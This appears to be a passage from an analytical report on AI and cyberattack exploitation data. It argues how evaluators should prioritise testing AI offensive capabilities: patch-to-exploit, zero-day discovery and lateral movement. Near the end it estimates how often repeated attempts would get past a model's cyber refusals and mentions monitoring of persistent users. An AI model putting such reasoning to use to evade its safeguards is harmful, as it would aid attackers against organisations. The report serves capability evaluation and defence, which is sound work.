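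The zero-day increase also depends heavily on August, when the count jumped to 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 zero-days, which leaves roughly 66 for January to July, or 9.4 a month. One month of data is too little to show whether attackers have started using AI to find zero-days on a larger scale.

Exploitation of known vulnerabilities more than doubled, but attackers also had many more published flaws to exploit. Google found that one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been exploited, which implies about 7,600 disclosures a month. VulnCheck's data imply roughly 4,100 a month for the second half of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, monthly disclosures grew by about 85%, enough to explain much of the increase in exploitation even if attackers became no more skilled. AI may still be an indirect cause,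 since researchers' use of it contributed to the growth in disclosures.

VulnCheck's much longer list shows only 10% more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. The list ends in June, before Google's August jump, and includes many old flaws and minor products. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, which excludes the old ones, also held steady at roughly 200.

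In Rapid7's data for July to September 2026, attackers took three days on average to exploit a newly disclosed serious flaw, and 71% of exploitation began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). If all 43 vulnerabilities covered became public during the quarter, the data leave out flaws that attackers were slower to exploit. Adding ten flaws first exploited after 120 days would raise the average from 3 days to 25. The three-day figure therefore can't show that attackers have become faster since 2025, when Rapid7's mean was 28.5 days.

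Rapid7 doesn't attribute the speed to AI. Its researchers found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports they tracked, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, says vulnerability discovery with AI has exploded but a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is a share of reports, not attacks. It misses AI use that nobody recognized, and reports may give AI extra attention because it is new.

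More detailed data could help show whether AI is helping attackers build exploits faster or whether they mainly have more published flaws to choose from. The number of exploited flaws should grow in both cases, but the delay between a patch and the first attack should stay about the same unless attackers are building exploits faster. Any shortening should be greatest for software whose patched and unpatched versions are easy to compare. Google could test this by publishing the patch date, first known attack and product type for each of the 268 exploited vulnerabilities on its list, and by updating the list a year later to include those that attackers took longer to exploit.

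## How to set priorities for assessing AI capabilities from this evidence

Exploitation data can't yet show how much AI adds to attacks, so evaluators have to estimate it when they decide what to test first. They could start with whether a system can write exploits for known vulnerabilities, find new vulnerabilities, or use other skills, such as deceiving people or moving through a network. Most specialists describe the threat that worries them, which implies a testing order, but few argue for one directly.

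### The case for testing known vulnerabilities first

Garrity comes closest to this position. He finds that attackers keep targeting public-facing technology such as content management systems and edge devices. He also expects advanced models to help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do. If he is right, the main danger from AI is attacks on flaws that already have a patch.

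Attacks on flaws that already have a patch are common, and slow patching keeps leaving systems exposed. Less skilled attackers can also exploit these flaws, because the patch helps show where the flaw is. AI that turns patches into exploits could therefore enable attacks by people who could never have found a zero-day. This capability is also practical to test, because testers know the flaw in advance and can score results quickly and repeat the test on many products.

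The main objection is that many of these attacks don't need AI. Attackers can already download working exploits for many old flaws, and getting an exploit sooner helps them little where owners patch slowly. The case for assessing AI is much stronger for flaws that vendors patched in the last few weeks and that have no public exploit code.

### The case for testing discovery first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company's models need extra safeguards. It says that novel operations, such as those that use new zero-days, "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce".

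Zero-days have no patch when attackers first use them, and a single one can expose many wealthy organizations at once, as in the Oracle campaign. AI might also make zero-days much less scarce. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's specialist security model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

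Stolen source code could make vulnerability discovery even more dangerous. Charrier and colleagues describe how the spies behind the Brickstorm malware stole intellectual property from technology companies in 2025, potentially including source code. The spies could search that code for flaws in products the companies' customers use, and a model that reads code quickly would make the theft more valuable to them.

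A criminal who already has enough unpatched machines to attack gains little when new vulnerabilities become easier to find. Many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Finding flaws also helps defenders. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, along with proposed patches.

OpenAI's claim also depends on the kind of harm it wants to prevent. Its framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the median ransom in Verizon's data, it would take about 700,000 payments to reach even $100 billion. A company preparing for such disasters can reasonably put discovery first, but a different capability may do the most harm to clinics and small firms next year.

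### The case for testing other skills first

Most of the breaches Verizon recorded didn't begin with an exploit. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, 48% of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier, and many of those incidents resulted from weak login security. In phishing simulations, people clicked 40% more often on lures sent by voice or text message than by email. AI that impersonates colleagues or tests stolen passwords could do harm without exploiting any vulnerability.

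Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker in Anthropic's data. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The finding may be partly circular, because they say their scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, make a related argument for Google DeepMind. They say that testers pay a lot of attention to exploitation but often overlook evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access). Their method has four stages:

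1. Collect representative attacks.
2. Find the phases of each attack that cost the attacker most.
3. Build tests for those phases.
4. Estimate how much the AI system would reduce the attacker's total cost.

For the second stage, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would cost a colleague of median skill, without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2017 Equifax breach. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the attack. The average shares were:

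| Phase | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% |
| Installation (getting a lasting foothold) | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 17.6% |

The three phases after entry account for about 27% of the cost, which is evidence against testing those skills first. Exploitation's share is misleadingly small because some of the work of building an exploit is counted as weaponization. However, Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact. Ransomware groups, which seem to be limited mainly by their work after entry, may divide their costs quite differently.

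The claim that AI is especially promising for evasion is also out of date. It rested on tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded in 40% of operational security tasks, including evasion, but only 6% of exploitation tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer. Weak exploitation skills are therefore no longer a reason to prioritize assessing other capabilities.

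### Prevalence is not uplift

All three arguments become misleading if we assume that AI would most increase the most common kind of attack. How often attackers use a method now doesn't show how much uplift AI would give them in using it.

Suppose attackers make 900 break-ins a year with exploits that anyone can download, and 100 with exploits that somebody has to build from a recent patch. An AI system that can build an exploit from a patch in an hour adds nothing to the 900, because those attackers already have working exploits. If it triples the 100, it causes 200 extra break-ins. An assessor who chose targets by prevalence alone would mostly test the system on flaws that already have public exploits, and would miss this effect.

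If those attackers had enough exploits but too little time to search the networks they enter, the 100 would grow much less. Rarely used methods need the same care. Few of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude for lateral movement, which could mean that AI is of little use for it or that few attackers have yet learned to use AI this way.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI could meaningfully help attackers. OpenAI's framework has a similar test, called "net new". OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if attackers couldn't achieve the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The comparison includes the scale of the attack, the kind of attacker and the cost. Attacks on known vulnerabilities can therefore pass the "net new" test if AI lets many more people carry them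 out.

### The calculation for 1,000 intrusions

An assessor can compare capabilities by estimating the harm that each would add:

*added harm = attacks that need the step × proportional increase due to AI × harm per attack − harm that defenders prevent with the same capability*

Suppose 310 of 1,000 intrusions begin with an exploit, the same share as in Verizon's sample. Assume that 248 of them used known vulnerabilities and 62 used zero-days. An ordinary intrusion does one unit of harm and a zero-day intrusion does three. If AI doubles the number of zero-day intrusions, it adds:

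*62 × 1 × 3 = 186 units*

Leaving defenders out for now, intrusions through known vulnerabilities would have to rise by 75% to add the same harm, because 248 × 0.75 × 1 = 186. More generally, the break-even increase is:

*break-even increase = (zero-day intrusions ÷ known-vulnerability intrusions) × harm ratio × increase in zero-day intrusions*

Speed alone is unlikely to produce a 75% rise. In the earlier exposure calculation, an exploit ready a week sooner gave an attacker 55% more opportunity over four weeks but only 8% more over a year. AI would probably also have to bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more products.

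Cost gives another rough estimate. If AI made the whole weaponization phase free, the attacks in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for 56% more of them (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). The estimate assumes that money is the only limit and that attackers spend all their savings on more attacks. It also ignores people who previously lacked the skill to attack.

Defenders can considerably reduce the harm from discovery. Suppose vendors use the same AI to find and fix flaws, and this prevents 31 of the 124 zero-day intrusions. The net increase is then 31 intrusions, or 93 units of harm, and the break-even increase for known vulnerabilities falls to 38%. But each fix is a patch that attackers can study. If those patches lead to 25 more intrusions at organizations that are slow to install them, discovery adds 118 units of harm and the break-even increase rises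 to 48%.

Defenders' gains depend on who can use the model. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, which could give vendors a head start over attackers. But a developer can't plan such limits until it knows what the model can do. It therefore makes sense to subtract defenders' gains from attackers' gains when deciding who gets access, but not when choosing what to test first.

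### Which assumptions reverse the order

The table assumes that AI increases intrusions through known vulnerabilities by 50%, except in the last row. Each row changes one assumption, and none includes defenders' gains.

| Assumption changed | Harm added through known vulnerabilities | Harm added through zero-days | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 186 | Discovery |
| Zero-days are 10% of exploit intrusions, not 20% | 140 | 93 | Known vulnerabilities |
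| Zero-days are 40% of exploit intrusions | 93 | 372 | Discovery |
| A zero-day intrusion does no more harm than any other | 124 | 62 | Known vulnerabilities |
| A zero-day intrusion does ten times the harm | 124 | 620 | Discovery |
| AI increases zero-day intrusions by 50%, not 100% | 124 | 93 | Known vulnerabilities |
| AI doubles intrusions through known vulnerabilities | 248 | 186 | Known vulnerabilities |

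Changing any one of the four assumptions can reverse the order, even without an extreme value. Known vulnerabilities come first if zero-days make up less than about 14% of exploit intrusions, if a zero-day intrusion does less than twice the usual harm, or if AI increases zero-day intrusions by less than about 67%. The rough minimum for the zero-day share among Mandiant's clients was 10%, so the first condition is plausible.

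The harm ratio is the hardest to estimate, because rare disasters can dominate an average. Suppose one zero-day intrusion in 10,000 did 100,000 times the harm of an ordinary intrusion. The average harm of a zero-day intrusion would rise from 3 units to 13, and intrusions through known vulnerabilities would have to increase by 325% to matter as much. No breach report can confirm or rule out a probability that small. Therefore, people who worry about attacks on power grids and people who worry about ransomware in clinics can agree on every figure in the DBIR and still choose different tests.

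All these results assume that extra intrusions add to the total. If criminal groups can handle only 1,000 victims, each new intrusion replaces another. Replacing 62 ordinary intrusions with zero-day intrusions would still add 124 units of harm, because each does two units more. But no matter how many exploits AI builds, replacing intrusions that use stolen passwords with ones that exploit known vulnerabilities would add no harm.

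If groups already have as many victims as they can handle, the most harmful AI system may be one that helps them handle more. The original 1,000 intrusions do 1,124 units of harm. If AI let the groups handle 17% more victims, with the same mix of attacks, it would add about as much harm as doubling the zero-day intrusions did in the first calculation. This is the best argument for testing early how well AI can do the work inside networks, and it holds even if most of those intrusions start with a known vulnerability.

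### What developers' thresholds cover

OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in cybersecurity. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. The table lists the ways a model could reach each rating and whether using known vulnerabilities alone would be enough.

| Rating | What the model can do | Could known vulnerabilities be enough? |
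|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Yes, if the targets lack some patches |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Unclear, because "discovery" might include recognizing a known flaw on a target |
| Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human help | No |
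| Critical | Plan and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Possibly, if the strategy is new |

The two routes to High are examples of how a model could remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so mass exploitation of recently patched vulnerabilities might also qualify. But OpenAI's explanations emphasize discovering new vulnerabilities more. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High models as those that can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions.

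OpenAI repeated the Critical wording in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it said it couldn't rule out that rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating in September, after experts saw the model find and exploit unknown flaws. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

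Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, also concentrates on severe risks and sets out the capability levels at which a model could pose them. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

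Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block requests for ransomware or mass data theft. Security work that could help either attackers or defenders goes through a program that verifies users. After their study, Anthropic also expanded its detection of the techniques that high-risk attackers use. These measures cover what attackers do after they break in, which a test of exploits alone would miss, but they depend on misuse that Anthropic has already noticed.

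Outside assessors often test discovery and exploitation together. One example is FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The challenges use real, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planted flaws or a set route to an exploit, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The test is realistic, but the total score doesn't show whether a model failed to find a flaw or found one and couldn't exploit it, which assessors need to know to set priorities.

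### Choosing the targets

Assessors who want to predict real intrusions should draw many of their targets from vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. That means testing more edge devices and content management systems, and fewer browsers. OpenAI recently tested exploit building on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but few of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025 were in browsers.

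The type of flaw also matters. Flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, often involve memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite its own data, and exploits for them can be difficult to build. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of 2025's zero-days to memory corruption. In business appliances exposed to the web, they often found command injection, which lets an attacker slip an instruction into ordinary input and can give reliable control with much less work. So a model that fails to exploit browsers might still be dangerous against these appliances.

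A random sample from a catalog would contain many WordPress plugins, some with few users. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws on Garrity's list for the first half of 2026. A better method is to divide the catalog by product type, set a quota for each, and favor flaws that still affect many machines on the internet. Testers should also include some flaws that attackers haven't exploited, because AI may make neglected products worth attacking.

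Tests of a model's ability to exploit known vulnerabilities should use flaws disclosed after its training data was collected. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of this ability, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on the new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on ExploitBench. Astra's perfect score on older flaws was therefore a poor guide to its performance on newer ones. The models may have seen answers to the older test in training, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

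Astra also used two zero-days during the test on recent flaws. If testers had checked only whether its attacks worked, they would have credited the model with exploiting known vulnerabilities when it had partly relied on finding new ones. Testers should record which flaw each attack uses and repeat the test, giving the model only the product at first, then adding the advisory, the patch, and finally public exploit code. If the model succeeds only once it has the patch, restricting access may matter most in the weeks after a release. If it succeeds with the product alone, slow patching isn't the main problem.

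### Reporting time, cost and uplift

A success rate says little about the patch gap unless testers also report when each exploit was ready. Suppose they give the same 20 newly patched flaws to two equally skilled teams, one with ordinary tools and one that also has an AI system. These results are invented:

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits 24 hours after disclosure | 2 | 9 |
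| After 7 days | 8 | 13 |
| After 28 days | 14 | 15 |
| Cost per working exploit after 28 days | $9,000 | $4,000 |

After one day, the team with AI has more than four times as many exploits as the team without it, though their totals are close after 28 days. That early lead matters most where owners patch quickly. Testers should measure time from disclosure and report the patch date separately if it differs.

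The cost should include failed attempts and people's working time. In this example, the team with AI spent $60,000 on 20 flaws and got 15 exploits, or $4,000 per exploit. Leaving out the cost of the five failures would lower the figure to $3,000. Testers should also repeat the comparison with less skilled teams, because AI may add little for experts but let beginners build exploits they couldn't build without it.

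Testers can check whether a laboratory exploit would work on customers' machines by trying it on several versions and configurations with ordinary detection software running. They can then check whether the model can reach a second machine. These tests would also measure some of the evasion and persistence that Rodriguez and colleagues say tests neglect.

Finally, testers should report results for both the unrestricted model and the version attackers can use. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including monitoring that may catch a persistent user. But testers who report only the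 refusal rate for single requests will underestimate what a patient attacker can get from the model.
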